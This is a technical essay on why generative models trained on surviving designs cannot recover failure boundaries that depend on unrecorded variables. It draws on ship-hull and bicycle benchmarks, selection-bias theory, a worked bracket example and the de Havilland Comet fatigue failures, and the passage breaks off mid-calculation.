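# When designs were selected on properties that their dataset does not record

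## Design datasets and the tests their contents survived

A design dataset describes things that people have built, proposed or found in nature, in a form that a computer program can learn from. Naval architects have datasets of hulls, metallurgists have tables of alloys, and biologists and chemists have large databases of proteins and drug molecules. Each entry contains a *design record*, which describes the design as a shape, a sequence, a composition or a molecular structure. Many properties missing from the record, such as the loads the design met in service or the quality of its welds, may also have affected whether it worked. Those that did are *unrecorded variables*.

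*MiDShip* (Bagazinski, Alam and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,753 computer-generated designs for the cargo holds of tankers, container ships and bulk carriers. Each design is a geometric record of 120 numbers: ten for the ship's class and main dimensions, 27 for the plates, and 83 for the girders and stiffeners that hold the plates in shape. Software checks each design against 25 rules on spacing, thickness and stiffness, which the team derived from the rulebook of the American Bureau of Shipping, and 5,274 of the designs satisfy all 25. Bagazinski and colleagues state that the dataset does not cover loads over the full vessel, buckling, fatigue or the demands of sailing in ice. The 120 numbers also do not record how well a shipyard welded the plates together.

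The other common kinds of record are shorter. A protein record is a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. The string for haemoglobin does not include the temperature or acidity of the blood in which the protein has to carry oxygen. An alloy record is a list of percentages. The record for one common engineering steel lists roughly 0.4% carbon and 1% chromium, but omits how hot the mill heated the metal and how fast it cooled, which can make the same steel soft enough to machine or hard enough to resist wear. A drug record lists a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. For aspirin, that takes about two dozen characters of text, with nothing about the dose or the people who took it.

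Few datasets are a fair sample of everything that anyone tried. Most contain only designs that survived some test, which may be a computer check, a certification test, the market, years of service, or natural selection. This test is the *survival filter*, and a design that passed it is a *survivor*.

A *generative model* is a program that learns which records are common in a dataset and produces new ones like them. Training one on designs that worked is appealing in large part because its output may meet requirements that nobody has written down. No naval architect can list every condition that a ship must meet, but ships that worked met those conditions, so a model that imitates them closely may produce designs that do too.

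Researchers have seldom tested that hope rigorously. *PhysicsBench* (2026) reports that they rarely evaluate generative models on industrial geometry under real manufacturing constraints. The usual scores measure resemblance to existing shapes, and *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) points out that they don't measure whether a part can carry a load. DeepCAD, a dataset behind several systems that generate CAD models from text, consists mostly of very simple shapes and has no labels relevant to engineering.

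A model trained only on valid designs can still produce invalid ones for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The constraint may depend entirely on recorded quantities, but without examples of failed designs, the model can only estimate where the valid ones stop. Or the constraint may depend on something that nobody recorded.

### When the failures are missing

The ship hulls in *Ship-D* (Ahmed and Bagazinski, 2023) are a clean case of missing failures. Ahmed and Bagazinski described each hull by 45 numbers, drew those numbers at random, and kept the hulls that passed 49 algebraic checks until they had 30,000. Together the checks ensure that a hull's surface has no holes and does not cut through itself. According to a follow-up study, *ShipGen* (Bagazinski and Ahmed, 2023), about one in 150 random draws passes. None of these hulls is a ship that sailed, and the checks used only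 the 45 numbers, so the dataset records everything that separates a valid hull from an invalid one.

Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, trained a generative model on the 30,000 valid hulls. Only about 6% of the hulls it produced were valid, which is about nine times the rate for hulls drawn at random but still low for a model trained on so many valid examples.

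One explanation for why models generate invalid designs is that their training data contain no failures. A model trained only on valid designs must, in effect, learn to separate valid from invalid without seeing any invalid examples. With unlimited data, model capacity and computing power, it could in theory reproduce the distribution of valid designs exactly. With a finite sample, some of its output falls in the gaps between examples, and in engineering, invalid designs often lie very close to valid ones.

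Their remedy, which they call negative data, is to train the model on failed designs as well. The model was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks. A generator produces candidate records, a discriminator learns to tell them from real records, and the generator learns to produce candidates that the discriminator classifies as real. An earlier method puts failed designs in the same class as the generator's own output, so that the generator has to move away from both. Regenwetter and colleagues gave the discriminator three classes instead: valid, failed and generated. They also rewarded variety, because a generator trained to avoid failures tends to produce only a few clusters of safe designs.

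They added 20,000 invalid examples for the hulls and ran the same comparison on eleven other engineering tasks. Most of these were much smaller, with about a thousand valid and a thousand failed designs each. For five of the twelve tasks, the table gives the percentage of generated designs that broke a constraint, averaged over seven training runs.

| Task | Valid designs only | Failures pooled with generated designs | Failures as a separate class |
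|---|---|---|---|
| Ship hull | 93.97 | 93.54 | 92.05 |
| Heat exchanger | 5.35 | 3.77 | 3.68 |
| Car side impact | 4.78 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| Bicycle frame | 4.77 | 2.85 | 5.46 |
| Pressure vessel | 1.30 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

On hulls, the share of valid output rose from about 6% to about 8%. The difference was statistically significant in the paper's test, although the runs of the three-class method had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Pooling the failures worked better for the pressure vessel and the car, while the three-class method made the bicycle frames slightly worse. On their project page, Regenwetter and colleagues report that constraint violations fell by 23 to 97% across more than a dozen problems, but on hulls they fell by only about 2%.

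Their best-known figure, a sixth as many invalid designs from an eighth as much data, comes from a two-dimensional test problem with six clusters of points, each with an invalid hole at its centre. A model trained on 16,000 valid points and no invalid ones put 11.9% of its output in the holes, while a model trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points put 2.0% there. Raising the number of valid points from 1,000 to 16,000 did not improve results on this problem, at least for a network of fixed size.

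The 6% figure for hulls should not carry much weight on its own. Bagazinski and Ahmed took random pairs of valid hulls from the same dataset and averaged their parameters, and 93.1% of the resulting hulls were valid. Averaging uses no failed examples and no neural network. The valid hulls evidently contain a good deal of information about the constraint, and the GAN failed to extract it. (One caution: Regenwetter and colleagues describe their hull constraints as including hydrodynamic targets, so the two studies may not have applied quite the same check.)

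Bagazinski and Ahmed also used 20,000 failed hulls in training a classifier to separate valid from invalid hulls. They combined it with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a hull record over many small steps. The classifier steered each step toward a valid hull, and 99.5% of the finished hulls passed. The study changed the type of model as well as adding failures, so the difference between 8% and 99.5% does not isolate the effect of the failed examples.

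A classifier can also reject bad candidates after generation. This works well but is slow. If 6% of a generator's hulls are good, Regenwetter and colleagues expect about 33 model calls for each accepted hull, and at least 222 in one case out of a thousand.

Later papers still present failed examples as a remedy, but claim less for them. *GLUE* (2025), on coordinating separate models for the parts of a larger system, calls them a partial remedy. *GenPFN* (2026), on small engineering datasets, repeats that they can improve constraint satisfaction, but adds that the available evaluated designs limit how well a model can be steered toward valid designs.

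*BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) tests the hope about unwritten rules more directly. It describes a bicycle by 64 parameters and checks it against 40 constraints. The training data are about 3,000 bicycles that people drew in the design program BikeCAD. In the standard setting, a method may evaluate up to a million designs and see every result. In the masked setting, the benchmark hides 26 of its 32 geometric checks, and the method has to infer them from the human designs. The other six stay visible because at least 5% of the human designs violate them, so the dataset would be a poor guide to those checks.

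With every check visible, six of the seven methods later tested with some checks masked produced sets of designs with no violations, and the seventh averaged 0.09 violations per design. With some checks masked, all seven did worse, averaging between 0.5 and 3.6 violations per design. Human-made bicycles selected only for passing the visible checks averaged 0.12.

These numbers give some support to the hope. The worst result came from an evolutionary search method that starts from valid bicycles but does not learn the distribution of the dataset, while the five generative models stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. Imitation seems to have carried over part of what the hidden checks require, but not enough to beat reusing old designs. GPT-5-high, the only large language model in the benchmark, was not run on the masked test, so the results leave open what a newer model with general knowledge of bicycles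 would infer.

The same dataset shows that selected designs reflect only the constraints used to select them. Of the human-made bicycles, 95% fail one of the benchmark's two strength checks and 80% fail the other. BikeCAD does not display tube thickness prominently on screen, and many designers never adjusted it. The dataset does record tube thickness, but the drawings never had to pass a strength test, so a model that imitated them would reproduce the weak tubes.

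### When the variable is missing

BikeBench also contains a small instance of the other difficulty. Six of its constraints concern the angles of the rider's joints, which depend on the rider's body and the kind of riding as well as on the bicycle, but its 64 parameters describe only the bicycle. The same record can therefore satisfy these constraints for a tall commuter and violate them for a short racer. To handle this, the benchmark supplies the rider's measurements as a separate input. Human-made bicycles selected with the riders known had no violations, while those selected before the riders were revealed averaged 0.11 violations each. The average is low because most of the constraints do not depend on the rider.

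Most engineering benchmarks cannot exhibit this problem, because software computes every check from the recorded design. *GenISys* (2026), a system that designs bulk carriers from 133 adjustable quantities under 187 engineering rules, states that a design satisfying all the rules is feasible within the modelled problem, but that the vessel still needs a detailed engineering assessment. High scores on such benchmarks are evidence about the effects of omitting failed designs from a dataset, but not about the effects of omitting variables.

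Real-world filters act on the whole object, including properties that its record omits. Suppose that two ships share the same 120 numbers in the MiDShip format, but one yard welded badly and its ship's hull cracks. Their common record now belongs with both the survivors and the failures. Negative-data training, as Regenwetter and colleagues formulate it, assumes that valid and failed designs occupy almost entirely separate regions of the space of records. These regions overlap when the deciding variable is missing. Adding more hulls of the same kind or using a better generator cannot distinguish two ships with identical records, and failed examples are less useful there than they were for the hulls.

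The claim at issue, under premises that the formal argument makes exact, is this: if survival depended on a property that the dataset does not record, no model of the records can recover the boundary between passing and failing, however much data it learns from. Six documented cases will test it:

- the de Havilland Comet, a jet airliner whose test fuselage passed while aircraft in service failed from metal fatigue;
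- the Björk-Shiley heart valve and its manufacturing defects;
- predictions of the strength of steel from its composition;
- protein sequences, in which the effects of natural selection mix with those of common ancestry;
- transport aircraft that operators converted to drop water and retardant on fires;
- drugs whose effects differ from one patient population to another.

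## The argument, its premises and a worked example

In an invented example, a workshop makes steel brackets from two drawings, A and B, in equal numbers. Customers use every bracket for a year, after which 90% of the A brackets and 30% of the B brackets are still sound. The workshop's dataset records only the drawing used for each bracket and, in some versions, whether the bracket lasted.

Let x denote the design record, which here is only the letter A or B, and let u denote the unrecorded variables, such as the depth of the flaws on a bracket's surface or the heaviest load it carried. The function g(x,u) gives the bracket's margin, for example its strength minus its load. The bracket survives when g(x,u) ≥ 0, written S = 1, and fails when g(x,u) < 0, written S = 0. The boundary separates the combinations of x and u for which the bracket survives from those for which it fails. Together, x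 and u determine the outcome, so anything that looks like luck counts as part of u.

Two further quantities concern the record alone. The *proposal distribution*, p(x), is how often people tried each design before the filter acted. In the workshop it is one half for each drawing. The *pass probability*, π(x), is the share of items with record x that pass:

π(x) = P(g(x,u) ≥ 0 | x)

Brackets made from the same drawing differ in their flaws and loads, so some pass and others fail. Here π(A) = 0.9 and π(B) = 0.3.

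### Four premises

A quantity is *recoverable* if unlimited data of the kind available would fix it uniquely, under the stated assumptions. The argument that the boundary is not recoverable has four premises:

1. The filter depends on u. For at least some records, a change in u alone can turn a pass into a failure.
2. The record does not determine u. Items with the same record have different values of u, and those values lie on both sides of the boundary.
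3. The model receives only x and at most S. It may get the records of survivors only, or the records of everything that people tried, each with a pass or fail label. It never gets a measurement of u.
4. The model has no other information about u. It has no proxy for u, no physical law that fixes g, and no knowledge of how u varies from item to item.

If the filter depends on u, and u varies in this way among items with the same record, then at least one record has a pass probability strictly between 0 and 1. Most of the argument below follows from this.

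A record often determines a property that the dataset has no column for. A protein record, for example, has no column for the three-dimensional shape into which the chain of amino acids folds, though that shape matters a great deal to whether the protein works. But the record does contain the amino acid sequence, which largely determines the shape.

Suppose that u = h(x) for some function h. Survival then depends on g(x, h(x)), which is a function of x alone, and every pass probability is either 0 or 1. A model that receives passes and failures can learn which records pass even without receiving u, so the argument fails. This would apply to the brackets if B brackets broke only because their drawing called for a sharp inside corner. The stress at that corner would be missing from the dataset, but the letter B would be a perfect proxy for it.

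Even then, the data cover only the combinations of x and u that occur. They do not show what would happen if someone changed one without the other, for example by grinding the corner smooth on a bracket that the dataset still lists as B.

The premise that the model has no other information is the hardest of the four to meet, and few real situations meet it fully. For example, an engineer knows that a heavier load never helps a bracket, and a language model trained on engineering textbooks has some access to that fact too. Assumptions and proxies can narrow the range of possible boundaries, and sometimes determine the boundary, so the argument applies fully only to a model that has neither.

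### Two worlds with identical data

Suppose that 10% of A brackets and 70% of B brackets have a deep surface flaw, because drawing B includes a recess that is hard to machine cleanly. Suppose also that 10% of A brackets and 70% of B brackets meet a heavy load during the year, because customers fit B to bigger machines. In world 1, a bracket fails if it has a deep flaw, whatever load it carries. In world 2, a bracket fails if it meets a heavy load, whether or not it has a deep flaw.

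The workshop is thinking of polishing every bracket, which would remove the flaws and leave the loads as they were.

| | World 1: deep flaws cause failure | World 2: heavy loads cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| A brackets that pass | 90% | 90% |
| B brackets that pass | 30% | 30% |
| A brackets that pass after polishing | 100% | 90% |
| B brackets that pass after polishing | 100% | 30% |

The dataset can contain only what the first two rows describe, and those rows are the same in both worlds. But the boundaries differ, and so does the right decision about polishing. If the workshop wrongly concludes that it is in world 1, it will pay to polish its B brackets and 70% of them will still fail.

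No algorithm can do better, because datasets from the two worlds have the same probability distribution. A learning algorithm turns a dataset into an answer, perhaps using random numbers, so its answers also have the same distribution in both worlds. If it answers that flaws are the cause with probability a in world 1, where that is correct, it gives the same answer with probability a in world 2, where that is wrong. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1. This holds for any number of brackets and any kind of model.

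The construction does not depend on the details of the brackets. Take all the items with some record x and rank them by u, from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. Let an item pass in one world when its rank is at most π(x), and in another world when its rank is at least 1 − π(x). The share that passes is π(x) either way, so the data have the same distribution in both:

P(x, S = 1) = p(x)π(x)

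P(x, S = 0) = p(x)(1 − π(x))

Neither formula contains u. But if the pass probability is 0.9, the tenth of items with the highest u fail in one world, and the tenth with the lowest u fail in the other. The two boundaries coincide only if π(x) is 0 or 1. Whatever the true boundary is, at least one of these worlds has a different boundary and produces the same data, so the data do not determine the boundary.

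The proof also shows that an assumption helps only if it rules out one of the worlds. Knowing that heavier loads never help would rule out a world in which the most lightly loaded brackets fail, but it would not distinguish the world of flaws from the world of loads, because heavier loads never help in either.

### What remains when the data are unlimited

If the dataset includes the failures and is arbitrarily large, a model can learn both pass probabilities exactly. How well can it then predict whether a given bracket will pass?

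For each record, a classifier has to predict either a pass or a failure. If it predicts a pass, it is wrong for a share 1 − π(x) of the items with that record. If it predicts a failure, it is wrong for a share π(x). The best classifier takes the smaller of the two. Writing E for the average over everything that people proposed, the minimum classification error is

E[min(π, 1 − π)] = ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.2

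So the best possible classifier predicts that A brackets pass and B brackets fail, and it is wrong about one bracket in five. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. It depends on the record and the filter together, not on the choice of model. Someone who knew g and could measure the flaws and loads would make no errors.

With little data, a classifier does worse than this. Suppose the workshop tests five brackets from each drawing and predicts the majority result for that drawing. About 16% of the time, three or more of the five B brackets will happen to pass, and the classifier will wrongly predict that B brackets last. Its average error, which also includes the much rarer mistake about A, is 23.6%. With 25 brackets from each drawing, the average error is 20.3%, and with more it approaches 20%. The extra 3.6 points in the small test are *estimation error*, which shrinks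 as more brackets are tested. The remaining 20 points come from the missing variable, and testing more brackets without recording that variable does not reduce them.

The ship hulls in *Ship-D* are at the opposite extreme because their checks used only recorded numbers. Every hull record therefore has a pass probability of 0 or 1, and the minimum error is zero. In principle, more data or a better model could have prevented all the invalid hulls that Regenwetter and colleagues got from their generative adversarial network.

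In practice it is hard to tell how much of an error rate comes from each source. The workshop has thousands of brackets with the same record, so it can count how many pass. That method doesn't work for a dataset like *MiDShip*, where each record has 120 numbers and two records will almost never match exactly. If a model's error rate stops falling as the dataset grows, the cause may be a missing variable or a model that is too simple for the pattern in the records.

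A low error rate is not evidence that a model has found the boundary. If every record in a dataset had a pass probability of 99.9%, a classifier that always predicted a pass would be wrong only once in a thousand times, but it would miss every failure. For products that rarely fail but do great harm when they do, the minimum error can be tiny even when the unrecorded variable determines which ones fail.

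### Rebuilding the survivors

Now suppose that the dataset contains only survivors, as most datasets do. Of every 100 brackets the workshop makes, 45 A brackets and 15 B brackets last the year, so 75% of the survivors are A. In general, the share of survivors with record x is p(x)π(x)/E[π].

Now train a generative model on the survivors, and suppose that it learns their distribution perfectly. It produces the letter A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The workshop builds what the model proposes. These are new brackets, with new flaws and new loads, so they pass at the ordinary rates for their drawings:

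0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

Every bracket in the training data passed, yet a quarter of the rebuilt ones fail. (That the survivors are 75% A and the rebuilt brackets also pass 75% of the time is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.) The general formula comes from multiplying the model's probability for each record by that record's pass probability and adding up the results:

pass rate of rebuilt survivors = E[π²]/E[π] = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75

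It can also be written as E[π] + Var(π)/E[π], where Var(π) is the variance of the pass probability across the proposals. The first term is the pass rate of the original proposals, 60%, and the second is the improvement from imitating survivors, 15 percentage points. Imitation therefore helps exactly to the extent that some records are more likely to pass than others. If every record had the same pass probability, so that u alone determined which proposals survived, copying survivors would be no better than copying proposals at random. If every pass probability were 0 or 1, all copies of survivors would pass.

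A perfect imitator inherits the filter's effect on unwritten requirements only to the extent that it shows up in the records. On average, its output is never worse than the original proposals. The workshop could do better than imitation by making only A brackets, 90% of which pass, but it would need to know that A is the better drawing. To raise the pass rate above 90%, someone has to change u, because choosing a different drawing can't raise it further.

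All of this assumes that the rebuilt items are new and have the same mix of flaws and loads as the original proposals. Retesting the old survivors would give different results. A bracket's flaws stay with it, so in world 1, where flaws determine which brackets survive, the old survivors would all pass a second year of service, provided that the first year did no damage. Loads vary from year to year, so in world 2, if each bracket meets a new load with the same odds as before, only 75% of the old survivors would pass again. A second test of the same items would therefore show which world the brackets came from, but a list of records with one label each does not include the results of a second test.

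### When a popular design looks like a safe one

With survivors alone, even the pass probabilities are out of reach. The data reveal only the product p(x)π(x), up to a constant factor, and many different histories lead to the same product. Three of them produce exactly the workshop's survivors:

| Share of proposals from drawing A | Pass rate of A | Pass rate of B | Share of survivors from drawing A | Pass rate of rebuilt survivors |
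|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 75% | 45% |

In the last row, A is by far the worse drawing. It makes up most of the survivors only because the workshop made nine times as many A brackets as B brackets. A generative model trained on these survivors would still produce A three times out of four, and most of its output would fail.

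A list of the designs people tried would solve this problem. If the workshop's order book gives p(x), dividing the survivors' frequencies by p(x) gives the pass probabilities up to a constant factor, which is enough to rank the drawings. If the order book also gives the total number of brackets made, the pass probabilities can be calculated exactly. Ahmed and Bagazinski drew their ship hulls at random from ranges they had chosen, so p(x) is available for that dataset, but companies seldom publish the designs they abandoned.

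The order book does not help with the boundary. It puts the workshop back in the position of having both passes and failures, where world 1 and world 2 still look the same.

### The selection-bias theorem

Statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called selection bias, which occurs when some members of a population are more likely than others to enter the sample. In a study of a job training programme, for example, people with higher earnings may be more willing to report them. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows when researchers can still draw correct conclusions about the whole population from such a sample.

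They want to find P(y|x), the distribution of an outcome y among members of the population with feature x. The available data are P(v|S = 1), where v stands for all the recorded variables and S = 1 marks those who entered the sample. They also assume a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, that includes S as a node. The graph shows which variables affect selection but contains no numbers or equations.

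Their definition of recoverability has the same form as the argument from two worlds. The target is recoverable if any two distributions that fit the graph and agree on the selected data must also agree on the target:

if P₁(v|S = 1) = P₂(v|S = 1) > 0, then P₁(y|x) = P₂(y|x)

The theorem is that P(y|x) is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if the graph makes Y and S independent given X. This means that among members with the same x, selection must not depend on y. P(y|x) is then the same in the sample as in the population. For instance, the weights of surviving B brackets are representative of all B brackets if survival does not depend on weight among brackets from the same drawing. Bareinboim and colleagues show that without this independence, no estimator will converge to the true value for every population that fits the graph.

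They prove the negative half by constructing pairs of populations that produce identical selected data. In the simplest graph, X affects Y, and Y affects selection. In one population, half the members have y = 1 whatever their x, and selection keeps a share α of those with y = 1 and a different share β of those with y = 0, so the proportion with y = 1 in the selected sample is α/(α + β). In the other population, that same proportion has y = 1 from the start, and selection ignores y. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, 75% of the sample has y = 1 in both cases, but the true figure is 50% in the first population and 75% in the second. These two cases are the first two rows of the table of histories, with the drawing in the role of y.

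The full proof covers every graph in which Y and S remain connected given X. In the supplement, Bareinboim and colleagues also show that when Y directly affects selection, almost any choice of probabilities gives a pair of populations with different answers. They add that the theorem extends to graphs with unmeasured variables, because these variables only allow more freedom in constructing such pairs.

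This theorem is about a distribution in the population, its data contain only survivors, and it allows y to be a recorded variable, so it does not prove the claim about boundaries. The argument from two worlds covers the remaining case, in which the dataset includes the failures but does not record the deciding variable.

The theorem also covers a case that the two worlds leave out. Suppose the workshop measures the flaws on every surviving bracket, so that flaw depth becomes a recorded y. If deeper flaws make survival less likely, the workshop still cannot tell from the survivors alone how common deep flaws were among all the brackets it made.

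The definition requires every combination of recorded values to have a positive probability among the survivors. The sharp cutoff in world 1, where no bracket with a deep flaw survives, violates this condition if flaw depth is recorded. But a sharp cutoff does not make the problem easier, because two workshops that made only A brackets and differed only in how many had deep flaws would have survivors with the same flaws.

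Data from outside the sample can change the verdict. Suppose that some variable c, such as age, appears in the selected data along with x and y, and also in an unbiased source such as a census, along with x. If Y and S are independent given x and c together, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c, S = 1) P(c|x)

where the sum runs over the values of c. The biased sample supplies the first factor and the census supplies the second. This condition is sufficient, but Bareinboim and colleagues do not prove that it is necessary.

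### Later extensions

Whether to polish the brackets is a question about the effect of an action, which is harder to answer than a question about a distribution. A randomised experiment does not remove selection bias, because selection may happen after the treatment. In *Identification of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2019) proved that an existing algorithm for finding effects when all the data come from a selected sample is complete, meaning that if it fails, no other method can succeed without further assumptions. They also gave a new algorithm for combining selected data with unbiased data on some of the variables. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) focuses on cases where recovery requires outside data, and *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025)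 extends the tests to experimental results.

Sometimes the survivors are the population of interest. An airline may want to know how a repair would affect the aircraft still in its fleet, not those it scrapped years ago. *s-ID* (2023) gives a complete algorithm for effects within a selected group when the data include every relevant variable. *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (Abouei, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2024) allows for unrecorded variables and gives a sound algorithm, meaning that any answer it returns is correct.

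These results assume a known causal graph, but the graph may not be known in practice. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) starts instead from a partial graph of the kind an algorithm can infer from data. Its method returns a formula for the effect within the selected group if the same formula works for every causal structure that the partial graph allows. The method reports failure if the effect is undetermined in even one of those structures.

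None of this work assumes a particular shape for the distributions involved, which is why its negative results are so strong. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) explain in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* that when such an algorithm fails, no answer can be obtained unless the researcher strengthens the assumptions.

In *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) strengthen the assumptions by restricting the distributions to certain families. They prove that the average effect of a treatment is recoverable if and only if any two candidate distributions with different effects would also produce different selected data. Several common families meet this condition, including the normal and log-normal distributions, even when selection depends on the outcome. For example, suppose that flaw depth across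 all brackets follows a bell curve and that every bracket with a flaw beyond some depth fails. The surviving brackets then cover only part of the curve, but that part is enough to determine the rest.

This is an exception to the earlier impossibility results, but it depends on the assumed family being right, and data from survivors alone offer little way to check the part of the curve that selection removed. Qiu and colleagues tested their estimators on 10,000 health records from the American research programme All of Us, with an artificial outcome that they generated to fit their assumptions. After a selection step left about 2,500 records, the estimators reduced the bias substantially but did not eliminate it.

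Their method also requires the data to include the variables that drive selection. It could help a workshop that had measured the flaws on its surviving brackets, but not one that had recorded only the letters A and B.

### Three readings of the claim

The statement that no model of the records can recover the boundary can be read strictly or more loosely, and not all of these readings follow from the premises.

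Read strictly, the conclusion follows from the four premises. The boundary cannot be recovered from the dataset, however large it grows and whether or not it includes failures. In practice, this matters for decisions that would change u, such as whether to polish the brackets, limit their loads or buy better steel, because the letters A and B provide no guidance on them.

On a looser reading, a model cannot predict with certainty whether a particular item will pass. This follows for exactly those records whose pass probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that the workshop had a third drawing, C, so thin that the bracket broke under even the lightest load. Load would still break the bracket, and the dataset would still omit load, but a model could predict every C failure correctly. For an A bracket, a model can at best predict a 90% chance of passing. That forecast is accurate, and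 an insurer or a buyer of spare parts could use it.

Even on the argument's premises, a model can learn something about the filter. If the dataset includes failures, the model can learn that A is three times as likely to pass as B, and the workshop can raise its pass rate from 60% to 90% by dropping B. The model can also learn that one A bracket in ten fails for reasons outside the record, which gives the workshop a reason to examine the broken A brackets. If the dataset contains only survivors, the model learns less, but imitating them still raises the pass rate from 60% to 75%.

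A model trained this way learns a fact about the drawings combined with one year's surfaces and loads. If customers begin to fit A brackets to heavier machines, the pass rate of A will fall in world 2 and stay at 90% in world 1, and no one can tell from the old records which to expect.

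## Fatigue: the Comet fuselage that passed and the aircraft that failed

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service when it began flying for British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air at that height is too thin for passengers, so the Comet kept its cabin at a higher pressure than the air outside. The difference, which engineers called P, was about 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi). Each flight pressurized the cabin once and then released the pressure.

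By September 1953, de Havilland had inflated a section of Comet fuselage about 18,000 times before the metal failed. The following year, two Comets broke up in the air after 1,290 and 900 flights. The section and the aircraft shared a design, so a dataset of fuselage shapes would give them the same record x. It would not record that de Havilland had earlier taken the test section to twice its working pressure, which no Comet in service had experienced. That load history is one of the unrecorded variables in this case.

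### Why metal breaks under a load it can carry

A metal part that can hold a heavy steady load for years may still break under a lighter load that is applied and removed thousands of times, which is called *metal fatigue*. Repeated loading starts a tiny crack where the stress (the force per unit of area) is highest, and further cycles lengthen the crack until the remaining metal suddenly breaks. The closer the stress is to the level that would break the metal at once, the fewer cycles this takes. Three expert advisers explained in an appendix to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) that steel can bear a low enough repeated stress indefinitely, but aluminium alloys, such as the one in the Comet's skin, generally cannot.

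Windows make the problem worse. The pull in the skin has to pass around the opening, and it crowds together at the corners, which engineers call *stress concentration*. A rough calculation gives the scale. In a plain tube under internal pressure, the stress around the circumference is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. The Comet's fuselage was 10 feet 3 inches across, and the skin around its windows was 0.036 inches thick, as Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris report in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (1962). That gives

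8.25 × 61.5 / 0.036 ≈ 14,000 psi

The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a British government laboratory, later estimated the stress at the edge of one window corner at 43,000 psi, about three times as much. The windows looked square but had corners rounded to a three-inch radius. Each corner also had rivet holes around it, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the sharp edge of a hole might roughly triple the stress next to it.

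### The test that the fuselage passed

De Havilland knew it was going beyond earlier experience, and it trusted tests more than calculations. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its normal working pressure (P) without permanent deformation and to be strong enough for 2P. The company designed for 2½P and tested to 2P. Like the Air Registration Board, which wrote the rules, it believed that a cabin undamaged by 2P would not fail from fatigue at P during its working life.

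The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes the tests. De Havilland took a prototype fuselage to pressures between P and 2P about 30 times, and then to slightly more than P another 2,000 times. In the summer of 1953, when Comets were already in service and regulators had begun to draft fatigue rules for cabins, the company put the same fuselage through 16,000 more cycles to P. The test ended when the fuselage failed from fatigue at a window corner. De Havilland wanted a life of 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

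Accounts of the overloads differ. *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea*, Kobayashi and Terada's entry in Japan's Failure Knowledge Database, states that the fuselage lasted 18,000 cycles and that the testers applied 2P after every 1,000. The inquiry report gives the same total, 2,000 early cycles plus 16,000 later ones, but places the high pressures before the long run of cycles. It mentions a 1,000-cycle interval only for a later test on another fuselage, at 1⅓P. The report is not wholly consistent about the number of early overloads, since one passage gives about 30 and another gives two at 2P and nearly twenty at lower pressures. Its order of events is probably right, because the court heard de Havilland's own engineers. In every version the section reached 2P.

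### The aircraft that failed

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee looked for possible causes. It considered fatigue in the wings but thought fire more likely. De Havilland's designers still regarded the 18,000 cycles as proof that the cabin was sound. After many modifications, flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April G-ALYY broke up near Naples, killing 21.

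The RAE then submerged a third aircraft, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and simulated repeated flights by pumping water in and out of its cabin, while jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. It used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst as violently as a 500-pound bomb. G-ALYU had made 1,230 flights in service, and after another 1,830 simulated flights its cabin burst from the corner of an escape-hatch window. The total of 3,060 was about a sixth of what the test section had survived.

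Wreckage from Elba showed the same kind of failure. The first fracture ran through the corners of two small windows for radio aerials in the cabin roof, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole there. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the court called the same cause only "at least possible" for that aircraft.

### How one overload changed the metal

The test section's survival puzzled de Havilland. If the stress at a window corner was 43,000 psi at P, it should have been 86,000 psi at 2P, and the alloy breaks at about 65,000 psi. The company therefore doubted the RAE's estimate. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report explains that the section survived because the metal at the corner could stretch.

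Metal is elastic up to a certain stress, and returns to its original length when the load comes off. The specification for the Comet's alloy puts that limit at about 45,000 psi or higher. Beyond it, the metal stretches permanently and takes on little extra stress. As the pressure rose toward 2P, the small area at each corner reached the limit and stretched permanently, while most of the skin stayed elastic.

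When the testers released the pressure, the elastic skin shrank back to its original size. The metal at the corner was now slightly too long for its place, so the surrounding skin squeezed it. This squeeze, called residual compression, remained after the test. The next time the cabin inflated to P, the pull at the corner first had to cancel the squeeze.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Assume that the corner can never carry more than 45,000 psi and that the surrounding skin dictates how far it stretches. Removing 2P then takes 86,000 psi off a corner that had reached only 45,000, which leaves it at −41,000, where the minus sign means compression. Applying P adds 43,000:

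- In a new cabin, each flight takes the corner from 0 to 43,000 psi.
- In the overloaded cabin, each flight takes it from −41,000 to 2,000 psi.

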